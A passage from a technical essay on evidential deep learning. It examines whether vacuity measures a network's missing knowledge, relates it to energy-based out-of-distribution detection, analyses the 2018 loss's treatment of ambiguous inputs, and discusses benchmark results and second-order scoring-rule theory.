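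Training lowers the average loss over the training data, so the target applies only to inputs that could come from the same source. A digit classifier is never trained on a photograph of a cat, so the evidence it outputs for one depends on how the function it learned from digits happens to extend to other images.

With images, the extension is often helpful. To output 10,000 units of evidence for a familiar image, the network has to learn features that together produce a very high score. An unfamiliar image often contains fewer of those features, or weaker ones, so it gets less evidence. Chen and colleagues' CIFAR-10 networks fit this account, since they gave unfamiliar images much less evidence than familiar ones without having trained on any unfamiliar images.

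But the loss does not guarantee that the network will report little evidence far from its training data. Shen and colleagues trained a small network on 1,000 points from three clusters in two dimensions, using the loss analysed above. Its uncertainty estimates could not distinguish the regions around the clusters from regions with no data. One likely reason is that the network consisted of ReLU layers, which compute functions made up of straight pieces. A score that is rising at the edge of the data tends to keep rising further out, so a point far from every cluster can receive more evidence than a point inside one. Grefsrud and colleagues' evidential network was also confident far from its training data.

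Any method has to extrapolate beyond its data. Haußmann and colleagues fitted a curve with four methods, none of them evidential, using training points from only part of the range. Within that part, all four gave similar predictions and reliable 95% intervals. Outside it, their predictions and intervals depended on each method's built-in assumptions, and none of the intervals stayed reliable. In a method such as a Gaussian process, the assumptions are explicit in a rule for how quickly the curve may vary, while in an evidential network they are implicit in the architecture and training procedure.

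### The link to energy-based detectors

Shen and colleagues argue that evidential networks are better understood as a kind of energy-based detector, a method that Liu and colleagues introduced in 2020. Such a detector starts from the scores z_k of an ordinary classifier and computes the energy

−log(exp(z_1) + … + exp(z_K))

High scores give low energy. During training, the loss penalizes familiar inputs with energy above one threshold and unfamiliar inputs with energy below a second, higher threshold. At test time, high energy marks an input as unfamiliar.

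If an evidential network computes its Dirichlet parameters as exp(z_k), their sum is the concentration S, and the energy is −log S. Vacuity is K/S, so it ranks inputs in the same order as the energy. The evidential loss pushes S towards roughly 1/λ for familiar inputs, which corresponds to an energy threshold of log λ. With no evidence, S equals K, which corresponds to a threshold of −log K for unfamiliar inputs. For ten classes and λ = 0.0001, the thresholds are about −9.2 and −2.3.

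The match is closest for evidential methods that train on examples of unfamiliar inputs. The 2018 method uses no such examples, so nothing in its loss raises the energy of unfamiliar inputs, and their energy depends entirely on how the network extrapolates.

To test whether the Dirichlet mattered, Shen and colleagues replaced the loss with one that involves no distributions. The new loss is the squared difference between the logarithms of the parameters the network outputs and those of fixed targets, which are 1 + 1/λ for the labelled class and 1 for the others. The network detected unfamiliar images about as well as before. This is strong evidence that detection comes from training the network to give large outputs on familiar data, and that the theory behind those outputs contributes little.

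However, the simpler loss has a different optimum for ambiguous images because it averages logarithms. With λ = 0.0001, an image equally likely to be a 4 or a 9 gets a parameter of about 100 for each, instead of about 5,000. The image's vacuity is then nearly 50 times that of a clear image. This matters little for CIFAR-10, where most photographs are clear, but on ambiguous data the simpler loss would make many familiar inputs look unfamiliar.

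### Smaller penalties, better detection

If vacuity measured missing knowledge, each input would have a correct vacuity, and a detector should work best at the λ that produces it. If the network is instead an energy-based detector, it should work best at the λ that separates familiar from unfamiliar inputs most widely, whatever the size of the vacuity.

Shen and colleagues trained networks on CIFAR-10 with λ set to 0.1, 0.01, 0.001 and 0.0001, and measured how well they detected four sets of unfamiliar images, using average AUROC. Smaller values of λ generally gave better detection. The target concentrations for these values are 20, 110, 1,010 and 10,010, and an output with no evidence has a concentration of 10. The target for a familiar image is therefore about 1,000 times the no-evidence concentration when λ = 0.0001, but only twice it when λ = 0.1, which leaves little room to separate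 familiar images from unfamiliar ones.

So an engineer who tunes λ for detection will tend to choose a value that makes the vacuity of familiar inputs almost zero. This fits the energy-based explanation well. But a good detection score doesn't make the vacuity itself meaningful, because the tuning that improves the score also changes the vacuity by a factor of hundreds.

The low default λ may help explain why Shen and colleagues got better results from the squared-error method than other groups did, though the groups also used different networks. Their CIFAR-10 network, scored by mutual information, reached an AUROC of 0.96 for photographs of house numbers, compared with 0.75 reported by Carlotti and colleagues and 0.80 by Tang and colleagues. It reached 0.90 for pictures of clothing, 0.86 for other everyday photographs and 0.99 for distorted versions of the test images.

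The same method did much worse when the familiar data was CIFAR-100. It scored between 0.69 and 0.75 on the three collections of other images, and 0.51 on distorted CIFAR-100 images, which is no better than guessing.

### Is a correct ranking enough?

Someone who only wants to catch unusual inputs can reasonably ignore all this. A hospital that sends its most unusual 2% of scans to a second reader only needs vacuity to rank the scans correctly. It can set the threshold so that 98% of ordinary scans fall below it. Shen and colleagues recommend evidential methods as efficient detectors of unusual inputs, even though they reject them as measures of uncertainty.

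*Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* (2025) argues that missing knowledge is the wrong quantity for detecting unfamiliar inputs. As the training set grows, a Bayesian model becomes more certain about which function is correct, so its plausible versions disagree less, even about unfamiliar inputs. In the paper's experiments, detection based on this disagreement got worse with more data, and its performance approached that of a single network. By this argument, it may even be an advantage that vacuity doesn't shrink as data accumulates.

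However, this argument also creates a problem for defenders of evidential learning. If detecting unfamiliar inputs and measuring missing knowledge are different tasks, then doing well on the usual test of vacuity, which is detecting unfamiliar inputs, is no evidence that vacuity measures missing knowledge.

*Uncertainty Quantification for Machine Learning* (2025) compares three measures of missing knowledge and finds that mutual information is the best for detecting unfamiliar images with CIFAR-10, but that the best measure changes with the task. This supports judging each measure by its intended use. The paper also notes that the choice of unfamiliar examples shapes the detection task, so a good ranking on one collection may not carry over to another.

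Ranking inputs by vacuity is also valid only if they all have the same number of classes. In *Rethinking Vacuity for OOD Detection in Evidential Deep Learning*, McNamara (2026) proves that adding classes with no evidence to every input leaves the AUROC unchanged. In one test on multiple-choice questions, adding one such class to only the unfamiliar questions raised the AUROC from 0.58 to 0.85, with no change to the model. A system that applies one vacuity threshold to tasks with different numbers of classes could have the same problem.

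The ranking isn't always good either. In tests on ImageNet, a large collection of photographs, *probly* reports that evidential methods were among the worst at detecting unfamiliar images, even when those images were very different from the training data. Ensembles did clearly better than a single ordinary network. ImageNet classifiers usually have 1,000 classes. With λ = 0.01, the target probability for the true class of a perfectly clear photograph is then only 9%, and λ has to be about 0.00001 for it to reach 99%. A setting that works on CIFAR-10 can therefore fail badly on a task with more classes, although the results don't show whether this caused the poor detection on ImageNet.

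Some decisions need more than a way to spot unusual inputs. An engineer deciding when to stop collecting data needs a measure that falls as the data becomes sufficient, but the average vacuity of familiar inputs doesn't fall this way. Choosing which familiar inputs to label next is also hard. Suppose a training set contains 6,000 ordinary sevens and five with a bar through them. More labels would help most with the barred sevens, but the target evidence is 1/λ for both kinds. A real network may still give the barred sevens less evidence because it fits rare examples less well, and that difference could help the engineer choose. But better training would tend to remove the difference, because it comes from the network's failure to reach its target.

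## Are ambiguous inputs mistaken for unfamiliar ones?

Ambiguous inputs can be mistaken for unfamiliar ones under the original 2018 loss. Sensoy and colleagues penalise evidence only for classes other than the labelled one. When similar images have different labels, each plausible class is sometimes the wrong one, so training removes evidence from all of them. A perfectly trained network then gives an ambiguous input high vacuity, which is supposed to indicate an unfamiliar input. More examples don't help, because they add more conflicting labels. A penalty on all evidence avoids this problem because it pushes total evidence towards the same value, 1/λ, for ambiguous and clear inputs.

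Experiments on images and text fit this account, though none of them isolates the penalty as the cause.

### The best output for an evenly split input

The calculation below doesn't come from a published paper, but it uses only the 2018 loss. Take a two-class input whose label is a fair coin flip. The two classes are interchangeable, so the best output has the form Dir(a, a), with a mean of one half. Whichever label appears, the squared errors add up to 1/4 + 1/4 = 1/2 and the variances to 1/(2(2a + 1)). Resetting the labelled class leaves Dir(1, a), whose divergence from the flat Dirichlet is log a − 1 + 1/a. The expected loss is therefore

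1/2 + 1/(2(2a + 1)) + λ(log a − 1 + 1/a)

The variance term falls as a grows, which favours more evidence, while the penalty rises. They balance where

λ(a − 1)/a² = 1/(2a + 1)²

For λ = 1, the weight that the 2018 schedule reaches after ten epochs, the solution is a = 1.12. Each class gets 0.12 units of evidence, and the vacuity is 0.89. For λ = 0.1, a is 2.8 and the vacuity is 0.36. The number of training examples does not appear in the equation.

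By contrast, when an input is clear and its label is always the first class, the penalty never applies to that class's evidence, and the loss keeps falling as that evidence grows. No finite amount of evidence minimizes the loss, so vacuity tends to zero for any λ.

Most ambiguous inputs lie somewhere in between. If the first class has true probability η and the output is Dir(a, b), with mean m = a/(a + b), the expected loss is

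2(m − η)² + 2η(1 − η) + 2m(1 − m)/(a + b + 1) + λ[(1 − η)g(a) + ηg(b)]

where g(x) = log x − 1 + 1/x. Minimising this numerically gives the following outputs, with entropies in nats.

| True class probabilities | Best output, λ = 1 | Vacuity, λ = 1 | Expected entropy, λ = 1 | Mutual information, λ = 1 | Vacuity, λ = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 and 0.5 | Dir(1.12, 1.12) | 0.89 | 0.52 | 0.18 | 0.36 |
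| 0.7 and 0.3 | Dir(1.9, 1) | 0.70 | 0.50 | 0.14 | 0.34 |
| 0.9 and 0.1 | Dir(5.4, 1) | 0.31 | 0.37 | 0.07 | 0.15 |
| 0.99 and 0.01 | Dir(24.6, 1) | 0.08 | 0.15 | 0.02 | 0.03 |
| 1 and 0 | no finite optimum | tends to 0 | tends to 0 | tends to 0 | tends to 0 |

At λ = 1, vacuity follows the label split closely, so it measures ambiguity. Expected entropy (the usual measure of ambiguity) and mutual information (the usual measure of missing knowledge) also rise together, to the last decimal place shown. Ranking familiar inputs by either measure would give the same order.

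Dissonance, which measures conflicting evidence, also does badly. In the 90/10 case, the rarer class is wrong nine times out of ten, so the penalty removes all evidence for it. That leaves evidence for only one class, so dissonance is zero. Even for the evenly split input, dissonance is only 0.11, because there is so little evidence to conflict.

The effect is larger with more classes. In a ten-class task with λ = 1, an image that is equally likely to be a 4 or a 9 gets about 0.13 units of evidence for each of those digits and a vacuity of 0.98. An image of a cat that gets no evidence for any digit would have a vacuity of 1.

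### Is this a fault?

High vacuity on ambiguous inputs is close to what Sensoy and colleagues wanted. They meant the penalty to remove all evidence from inputs that the network can't classify, and nobody can reliably classify an input whose label is equally likely to be either of two classes. High vacuity on such inputs is useful to someone who only wants the network to withhold predictions that are likely to be wrong.

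Mistaking ambiguous inputs for unfamiliar ones is a fault if the user wants to know why the network is unsure. A scrawl halfway between a 4 and a 9 would look like a kind of digit missing from the training set. Someone choosing images to label by their vacuity would keep picking such scrawls, and labeling them would never lower it.

Memorisation is one thing that should weaken the effect in practice. The calculation applies only to the extent that the network treats differently labelled images as alike. A network that memorises its training labels can fit each image's label separately, so the loss rewards it for increasing the evidence without limit, even on ambiguous images.

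The other is a smaller λ. At λ = 0.01, the evenly split input gets Dir(25, 25) and a vacuity of 0.04, which is too low to suggest that the input is unfamiliar. A smaller λ can also change the order of the inputs. At λ = 0.001, the vacuity is about 0.004 for an even split and 0.011 for a 90/10 split, so the less ambiguous input looks slightly less familiar. With no penalty, the best output has unlimited evidence for every input. Similarly, when Pandey and Yu turned the penalty off, all their test samples ended up with low vacuity.

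This dependence on λ may explain why some demonstrations succeed in separating ambiguous inputs from unfamiliar ones. *Uncertainty-Aware Likelihood Ratio Estimation for Pixel-Wise Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2025) includes a small example with two overlapping classes. Where the classes overlap, the evidential classifier's Dirichlet is sharply peaked around an even split, as it should be for an ambiguous input with plenty of data. By the calculation above, this can happen when the penalty is weak or covers all evidence, but not under the 2018 penalty at full weight.

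### Vacuity and mistakes on MNIST

*Knowledge from Uncertainty in Evidential Deep Learning* (Davies, Roig Vilamala and colleagues, 2023), co-written by Kaplan, one of the method's inventors, proposed the same mechanism without working out the optimum. The paper's hypothesis was that the penalty removes evidence wherever the training classes overlap, so a measure meant to reflect only missing knowledge also reflects ambiguity.

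To test this, they trained 90 small LeNet classifiers on MNIST. For each digit, they compared the network's epistemic uncertainty, which is meant to measure its lack of knowledge, with its recall, the share of images of that digit it classified correctly. The correlation was −0.9975, so epistemic uncertainty was higher for digits the network got wrong more often. Zeros tended to have high recall and low uncertainty, and nines the reverse. For two related methods that also train on unfamiliar examples, the correlations were −0.49 and −0.40.

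The −0.9975 is a linear correlation, which a few extreme points can dominate. The rank correlation, which uses only the order of the points, was −0.85, which is still strong and about twice the −0.43 of both alternatives.

Recall measures mistakes, though, and high uncertainty is correct when mistakes come from missing knowledge. Missing knowledge is unlikely to explain why nines are harder than zeros, since each digit has thousands of training images, but the experiment doesn't rule it out. The experiment also doesn't isolate the effect of the penalty on evidence for the wrong classes. The rival with the correlation of −0.49 has a similar penalty, so the penalty can't be the whole explanation. Davies and colleagues attribute the difference partly to the rivals being trained on unfamiliar examples, which gives the concentration something else to represent.

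Davies and colleagues also trained with the marginal likelihood loss, one of the two that Sensoy and colleagues rejected, instead of the squared error. This loss makes the mechanism even stronger. It depends only on the Dirichlet's mean, so extra evidence for an evenly split input doesn't reduce it, and the best output is Dir(1, 1), with a vacuity of 1, for any positive λ. Davies and colleagues report that preliminary tests with the other losses gave consistent results.

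### Reading the class from the uncertainty

In a further experiment, Davies and colleagues kept only the output's overall uncertainty, a single number, and trained three simple classifiers to guess the class from it. The network for text was BERT. The table shows the best result of the three classifiers, in percent.

| Dataset | Classes | Accuracy from the uncertainty alone | Accuracy of the full network |
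|---|---|---|---|
| IMDB film reviews | 2 | 94.3 | 94.0 |
| Amazon reviews | 2 | 92.7 | 92.6 |
| Blog posts, by gender of author | 2 | 77.5 | 77.0 |
| Newsgroup posts, by topic | 20 | 76.2 | 80.1 |
| MNIST digits | 10 | 37.9 | 98.1 |

On the two-class text tasks, the uncertainty value alone was enough to identify the predicted class. Nearly all positive film reviews had one value, and nearly all negative ones had another. The value therefore can't be a measure of how much the network knows about an individual review.

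The calculation suggests an explanation, though it is a guess. Suppose the network sorts reviews into two groups and gives every review in a group the same output. The best output for each group then depends on how often its labels disagree with the prediction. If 5% disagree in one group and 7% in the other, the groups get slightly different amounts of evidence, and that small gap is enough for a simple classifier to tell them apart. A penalty on all evidence would give both groups the same total evidence.

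The gap nearly disappeared for the two methods trained on unfamiliar examples. On MNIST, the uncertainty alone gave an accuracy of about 15% for both, not far above the 10% from guessing. One of the two, Malinin and Gales's prior network, reached 55% on film reviews, where guessing gives 50%.

### A benchmark with human votes

The tests on MNIST measured mistakes rather than ambiguity. *Benchmarking Uncertainty Disentanglement* (Mucsányi, Kirchhof and Oh, 2024) measured ambiguity more directly, by how much people disagree about an image's label. For each photograph in ImageNet's validation set, it took the entropy of several annotators' labels as the true ambiguity. For CIFAR-10, it used labels from a similar collection called CIFAR-10H.

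The researchers reimplemented nineteen methods, including ensembles, dropout and evidential learning with the 2018 loss. On ImageNet, they started each method from the same pretrained network, trained it for 50 epochs and repeated the best settings with five random seeds. For the twelve methods that produce a second-order distribution, they used expected entropy to estimate ambiguity and mutual information to estimate missing knowledge. If the two estimates capture different things, they should often rank photographs differently.

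Mucsányi and colleagues found that the two estimates usually ranked inputs in a similar order. On ImageNet, their rank correlation was between 0.78 and 0.99 for all twelve methods. On CIFAR-10, it was at least 0.88 for eleven of the twelve. The evidential network's correlation was 0.9993, so its two estimates ranked the inputs almost identically. The calculation predicts this for λ = 1, the value they used on CIFAR-10.

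The correlation also has a simpler cause. Most CIFAR-10 photographs are clear, and for a clear photograph the network tends to output evidence for only one class. That output, Dir(e + 1, 1, …, 1), depends only on e, the amount of that evidence. Once e is above about 1, expected entropy and mutual information both fall as e grows, so they rank these photographs in the same order. The correlation would therefore be near 1 even if the network handled the few ambiguous photographs perfectly.

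On ImageNet, λ = 1 stopped the network from learning, so Mucsányi and colleagues lowered λ to 0.001. They attribute the failure to the size of the penalty, which grows with the number of classes. The two-class figures don't apply to a task with 1,000 classes, so the ImageNet result neither confirms nor contradicts them.

### Does more data reduce both estimates?

Mucsányi and colleagues also trained on 10%, 50% and 100% of CIFAR-10. The evidential network's average mutual information fell from 0.296 nats with 10% of the data to 0.083 with all of it. A measure of missing knowledge should fall as training data increases, as it did here. Shen and colleagues instead found a flat line when they penalised all evidence.

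But the estimate of ambiguity also fell, from 1.70 nats to 0.72, although the test photographs were the same each time. This is probably because the 2018 penalty responds to mistakes. With more data the network makes fewer mistakes, so training removes less evidence and both estimates fall. The final estimate is also far too high for photographs that are mostly clear; an ensemble of five ordinary networks gave 0.08.

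The same sensitivity to mistakes is useful for predicting which of a method's own answers are wrong. On ImageNet, the evidential methods did this considerably better than the rest, but they were also less accurate, and their advantage disappeared when Mucsányi and colleagues compared methods at similar accuracy.

### How much correlation is unavoidable?

Some correlation between the two estimates may be justified. Mucsányi and colleagues note that ambiguous photographs are rarer than clear ones in ImageNet, so a network should have learned less about them. To find out how much correlation this accounts for, they replaced the model's estimate of ambiguity with the entropy of the human votes and kept its estimate of missing knowledge. The correlation was then at most 0.45 on ImageNet and 0.39 on CIFAR-10. They attributed any correlation far above these values to the formulas that split the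 uncertainty in two.

The limit of 0.45 in this comparison doesn't show that true ambiguity and true missing knowledge are only weakly related. Human votes are noisy, and annotators agree completely on many photographs, which creates ties that no score can reproduce. On ImageNet, almost every method's best uncertainty score had a correlation of only 0.37 to 0.46 with the votes, so even a score designed to measure ambiguity would have a correlation of around 0.4.

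Paplhám, Waegeman and colleagues (2026) raise a more general objection in *Evaluating Epistemic Uncertainty*. If a network errs mostly on ambiguous inputs, the true values of the two kinds of uncertainty are strongly correlated, so accurate estimates of them will be correlated too.

Other results in the benchmark are harder to explain away. Distorting the ImageNet photographs should make them less familiar to the network, but it lowered the correlations between the two estimates only slightly. The estimates of ambiguity were almost always better than the estimates of missing knowledge at picking out distorted photographs, which is the opposite of what should happen in theory. Mucsányi and colleagues showed that a low correlation is possible on the same photographs. They got 0.15 by pairing the entropy of an ordinary softmax network with a score for how far a photograph's internal features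 lie from those of the training classes. However, they had tuned the second score on distorted photographs like those in the test, which gave it an advantage.

### Testing missing knowledge on familiar inputs

Paplhám and colleagues propose replacing the correlation with a test based on regret, the extra loss from using a network's own class probabilities instead of the true ones. They estimate the true probabilities from human votes. A good measure of missing knowledge should be high where regret is high. The test works on familiar inputs, so it can detect a method that mistakes ambiguity for missing knowledge.

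For example, at λ = 1, the network correctly predicts one half for each class on the evenly split input, so its regret is zero, but its vacuity is 0.89. On a dataset with many such inputs, vacuity would flag predictions that need no improvement.

Paplhám and colleagues compared fourteen methods on CIFAR-10H. Ranking the methods by regret gave a largely different order from ranking them by how well they detected unfamiliar inputs. Some methods were near the top by one criterion and near the bottom by another.

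In *A Ground-Truth Framework for Uncertainty Disentanglement with Posterior Risk*, Wizgall, Tirpitz and colleagues (2026) took the inputs of 13 real datasets and, instead of using human votes, drew artificial targets from known random processes. This let them calculate both the ambiguity and the missing knowledge at every point. They then measured how much more entangled each method's estimates were than the true quantities, which answers Paplhám and colleagues' objection. The targets are numbers rather than classes, so the results don't transfer directly to the 2018 loss, but the same design would work for classification.

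### Deliberately ambiguous digits

Researchers can also create ambiguous images deliberately. *Deep Deterministic Uncertainty* (2021) introduced Ambiguous-MNIST, a set of digits halfway between two classes. A generative network encodes two real digits as lists of numbers, mixes the lists and decodes the result into a new image. Each image gets several labels, drawn at random from the probabilities that an ensemble of classifiers assigns to it. Ambiguous-MNIST has 60,000 training images, and Dirty-MNIST combines them with an equal number of ordinary digits.

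Dirty-MNIST is close to the case in the calculation, because the same image appears with conflicting labels and a network can't memorise them all. If the calculation is right, a network trained on this dataset with the 2018 loss and λ = 1 should give ambiguous digits nearly as much vacuity as letters, and reducing λ should sharply lower the vacuity of the ambiguous digits. Training a second network with a penalty on all evidence would show whether exempting the true class causes the high vacuity.

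This works only if the training set includes the ambiguous images. *Generating and Detecting True Ambiguity* (2022), which presents another generator, AmbiGuess, says that some of its images may be impossible to encounter in the real world. One image combines a 0 with the top bar of a 7, so that both digits are visible. Such an image is unfamiliar to a network trained only on ordinary digits, so high vacuity would be the correct response.

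### What people disagree about

Naturally ambiguous images avoid that problem, and faces are a good source of them because people often disagree about expressions. *Interpretable Uncertainty Routing Separating Emotion Ambiguity from Distribution Shift* (2026) tests separate scores for ambiguity and missing knowledge on FERPlus, a collection of faces whose expressions were each labelled by several people. The rank correlation with annotators' disagreement was 0.66 for the ambiguity score and 0.59 for the missing-knowledge score. The AUROCs for detecting the faces with the most disagreement were 0.90 and 0.86, respectively. The two scores were not interchangeable, since unfamiliar images tended to have high missing-knowledge scores, but faces that people found hard to read would often have received high missing-knowledge scores too.

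Human disagreement is an imperfect standard for ambiguity. In *Does Model Uncertainty Track Human Ambiguity?* (2026), the uncertainty of single models correlated only 0.24 to 0.55 with human disagreement on CIFAR-10H and a set of faces. The match was better on the faces, where the training labels came from majority votes. People and networks may also find different things confusing. For example, a person can use experience to fill in a detail lost in a small, blurred photograph.

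A decisive test would need some images that are ambiguous but common and others that are clear but rare, all with enough votes to estimate the true class probabilities. *Decomposing LLM-Judge Uncertainty to Target Expert Labels* (2026), a study of text, reports that no public dataset combines many labels per item with real differences in familiarity. Researchers could build one by removing most of the clear examples of one class from CIFAR-10's training set and testing on the photographs in CIFAR-10H. Vacuity should then rise for clear photographs of that class and stay low for ambiguous photographs of the other classes.

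## Can any training loss teach a network to report its own ignorance?

A loss that scores each output against a single label can't, on its own, teach a network to report its ignorance. It can reward the network for predicting the right class probabilities, but not for reporting how well the data supports them. No loss of this kind, whatever its formula, will make vacuity follow the amount of training data. A prior over whole models can supply what the loss lacks, but it brings back much of the computation that evidential learning was designed to avoid.

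### How a loss rewards honest probabilities

A proper scoring rule is a loss that is lowest on average when a forecaster reports the true probabilities. It is strictly proper if every other report does worse. Suppose a coin lands heads 70% of the time, and a forecaster who reports the probability m pays (1 − m)² after heads and m² after tails. The average payment is

0.7(1 − m)² + 0.3m² = (m − 0.7)² + 0.21

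which is lowest at m = 0.7. The logarithmic loss has the same property. The absolute error does not, because the average payment is then 0.7 − 0.4m and the forecaster does best by reporting 100%.

This works even if nobody knows the 70% figure. Each toss is a random draw from the probabilities the forecaster is trying to report, so over many tosses the payments favour the right answer. Rewarding an honest second-order distribution in the same way would require random draws from that distribution, each of them a class-probability vector. Bengs and colleagues point out that no such sample can exist, because an input has only one true probability vector, which is fixed. The second-order distribution describes what a learner believes about that vector, and no dataset records what the learner would be justified in believing.

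### Two coins with the same best report

Bengs, Hüllermeier and Waegeman (2023) turned this observation into a general question in *On Second-Order Scoring Rules for Epistemic Uncertainty Quantification*. Suppose a learner's belief is a second-order distribution Q, and it reports R, which may differ from Q. Is there a loss L(R, y), computed from the report and one label y, that makes R = Q the best choice for every Q?

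By the learner's own lights, the class probabilities are a draw from Q and the label is a draw from those probabilities. If m_k is the mean probability of class k under Q, the learner expects to pay

m_1 L(R, 1) + … + m_K L(R, K)

This sum depends on the belief only through its mean. The beliefs about coins A and B both have a mean of one half, so any given report has the same expected loss for someone who has studied coin A and someone who knows nothing about coin B. A report that is best for one is therefore best for the other, so no loss of this form can be strictly proper.

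According to a more ambitious theorem in the 2023 paper, a loss can't even be proper if it meets either of two sets of conditions. The first set describes a continuous loss that is lower for a label exactly when the report gives that label a higher mean probability. The second describes losses that are sometimes lower for the report with the lower mean probability for the observed label, as losses with a strong penalty on evidence are, and adds a condition on the losses for the remaining labels. Bengs and colleagues say that the two sets don't cover every possible loss, and conclude only that there "seems to be" no suitable one.

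The part about continuous losses is too strong as worded. With two classes, the squared error of the report's mean satisfies the stated conditions, and an honest report minimises it. But every other report with the same mean also minimises it, so this loss can't teach a network how wide its distribution should be. The two coins are enough to prove the failure of strict properness, which is the part that matters for evidential learning.

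The argument assumes one label per report, which is usually the case with images. Someone who knows nothing about coin B should expect two tosses of it to match with probability 2/3, while for coin A the probability is 0.5005. A loss computed after both tosses could therefore score the two beliefs differently.

Shen and colleagues correctly point out that the result also doesn't cover a loss that compares the output with a complete second-order distribution obtained in some other way, for instance from the predictions of an ensemble. They suggest that it doesn't cover the usual evidential losses either, because one can rewrite them as a distance from a target Dirichlet. This is less convincing, since each of those losses is still computed from an output and one label, and the resulting target contains no information about how much data the network has seen.

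### Why certainty wins without a penalty

The 2018 loss and its relatives average an ordinary loss over class probabilities drawn from the distribution the network outputs. Bengs and colleagues compare this with scoring a forecaster who picks a prediction at random from the range they consider plausible. Picking at random makes the forecaster do worse, as a simpler case shows. If a coin lands heads 70% of the time, someone who guesses heads on a random 70% of tosses is right 58% of the time, while always guessing heads would make them right 70% of the time.

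The same thing happens one level up, for distributions over predictions. By Jensen's inequality, a convex loss for the average prediction is at most the average loss of the individual predictions. Squared error and logarithmic loss are both convex, so replacing a spread-out distribution with a single point at its mean never raises the loss.

Suppose a coin lands heads 7 times in 10. Starting from a flat prior, Bayes' rule gives Dir(8, 4), whose expected squared error averages 0.456 over those ten tosses. Complete certainty that the probability of heads is 0.7 gives a lower error, 0.420. After a single toss that lands heads, the Bayesian answer, Dir(2, 1), has an expected error of 0.333, while complete certainty that the coin always lands heads has an error of zero. A Dirichlet can't shrink to a single point, so a network trained to minimize this error keeps adding evidence without ever reaching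 a minimum.

Bengs and colleagues set two requirements for an acceptable loss. They apply to the second-order distribution that minimises the loss on N tosses of one coin:

- Its uncertainty should on average never rise as N grows, and should fall at some point.
- As N goes to infinity, it should narrow to a single point at the true probability.

An unpenalised loss fails on uncertainty, because it reports none at any sample size.

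### What happens when the loss has a penalty

Bengs and colleagues then added λ times the KL divergence from the flat distribution and proved two further theorems. The best output never narrows to the truth if λ is too large, and it is a single point if λ is too small, however few tosses there have been. They acknowledged that some values in between might not be covered by either theorem.

Shen and colleagues found that both proofs wrongly set the differential entropy of a single point to 0, when it should be minus infinity. For a coin, 0 is the entropy of the flat distribution, so the proofs in effect did not penalise complete certainty. With the correct value, the penalty on a single point is infinite for any positive λ, and the theorem about small λ no longer holds. The conclusion about large λ, that the best output fails to narrow to the truth, now holds for every positive λ.

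The requirement that uncertainty fall with more data also fails for every positive λ, at least with the expected cross-entropy. If a fraction h of the tosses came up heads, the best output is

Dir(1 + h/λ, 1 + (1 − h)/λ)

This is the target Dirichlet with the observed fraction in place of the true probability, so its vacuity doesn't depend on the number of tosses. So Bengs and colleagues were right that training with the penalised loss gives a wrong measure of missing knowledge, though one of their proofs doesn't show it.

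Setting λ = 1/N would make the output Dir(1 + heads, 1 + tails), which is the exact Bayesian answer. Bengs and colleagues consider a λ that shrinks as data accumulates, but object that someone outside the learner would then control its uncertainty. That objection seems a bit harsh for one coin, since N is the number of tosses. It is stronger for images, where the same λ has to apply to every kind of input.

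### A simulation that seems to show the opposite

Bengs and colleagues also simulated between 10 and 100,000 tosses of a coin and searched for the second-order distribution with the lowest penalised squared error. To measure its width, they divided the range from 0 to 1 into 1,000 bins and computed the entropy in bits, which is 9.97 for a flat distribution and 0 if all the probability falls in one bin. For a fair coin with λ = 1, entropy fell from 9.6 after 10 tosses to 3.2 after 100,000. The learner's uncertainty seems to shrink with experience, as it should, which at first sight contradicts their argument.

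The likely explanation is that the simulation scaled the penalty differently from the loss that the paper criticises. That loss applies the penalty once per toss, so the penalty grows as fast as the data and N cancels out. But for λ of 0.1 and above, the reported entropies depend on the ratio N/λ. They are almost identical for 100 tosses with λ = 1 (8.189) and for 1,000 tosses with λ = 10 (8.190). This would happen if the simulation applied a single penalty to the summed loss. The best distribution would then be close to a bell curve with variance λ/(2N), so its entropy can be calculated and compared with the reported values.

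| Tosses of a fair coin, λ = 1 | Reported entropy | Calculated, one penalty in total | Calculated, one penalty per toss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 8.19 | 8.19 | about 9.96 |
| 1,000 | 6.43 | 6.53 | about 9.96 |
| 10,000 | 4.94 | 4.87 | about 9.96 |
| 100,000 | 3.22 | 3.21 | about 9.96 |

The simulation almost certainly didn't test the loss the theorems cover, so its falling entropies are no evidence that a penalty applied to every example works. They do show that applying the penalty once would work for a coin.

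### Can a prior supply what the loss lacks?

Bengs and colleagues contrast the evidential penalty with a prior in ordinary Bayesian learning. A prior over the network's weights adds one term to the loss summed over the whole dataset, so its influence fades as examples accumulate. The evidential penalty keeps its influence however many examples there are, because each one adds another penalty term. In both of their papers, Bengs and colleagues conclude that learning to represent missing knowledge has to be Bayesian and needs a prior.

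In that sense, the answer is a qualified yes. Variational methods for Bayesian neural networks minimise a loss of the right form, but they learn a distribution over whole networks, so they normally need the many forward passes that evidential learning was meant to avoid.

A Bayesian learner also needs someone to choose its prior. A poor prior about a coin does little harm after a few hundred tosses, but the data may never correct a poor prior about a kind of image that never appears in training. Jiménez and colleagues note that the choice of prior becomes quite arbitrary in large Bayesian networks. A Bayesian learner's uncertainty does respond to the amount of relevant data, unlike uncertainty trained with the evidential loss, but it can still be too high or too low.

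### Retraining on fresh data

If missing knowledge has no ground truth, it is hard to say what a network should have reported. Jürgens and colleagues propose comparing its output with the predictions of ordinary classifiers trained on new data. One draws a fresh training set of N examples from the same source, trains a classifier on it and records its class probabilities for the input x. After many repetitions, these predictions form what they call the reference distribution.

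For a fair coin tossed 1,000 times, the prediction is the observed share of heads. Its standard deviation across repetitions is 0.016, which agrees with the Dirichlet for coin A. With ten tosses the standard deviation is 0.16, so the reference distribution widens when data is scarce, as a measure of missing knowledge should.

The reference depends on the architecture, the loss and the training algorithm, so Jürgens and colleagues don't present it as the truth. It can also differ from what a learner has reason to believe. If a coin has two heads, every repetition gives 100% heads, even with only one toss each, so the reference has no width. But someone who had seen a single toss shouldn't be that sure. The reference measures how much a prediction varies from one training sample to another, which a learner with only one sample can't observe directly.

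Their theorems compare this reference with the output of evidential training. The marginal likelihood loss depends only on the output's mean, so many outputs minimise it equally well, whether or not their width matches the reference. For losses that average over the output, such as the expected squared error, the theorems extend the coin result to networks. A flexible enough network minimises such a loss by putting all the probability on one point at every training input. The reference for a limited dataset generally has some width, so this output can't match it.

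A penalty changes this by fixing how much uncertainty the network reports in total. Jürgens and colleagues show that training with a penalty is equivalent to minimising the unpenalised loss while holding the summed uncertainty of the training inputs at a level set by λ, which they call an "uncertainty budget". If λ is very small, the budget is too small for the network to match the width of the reference.

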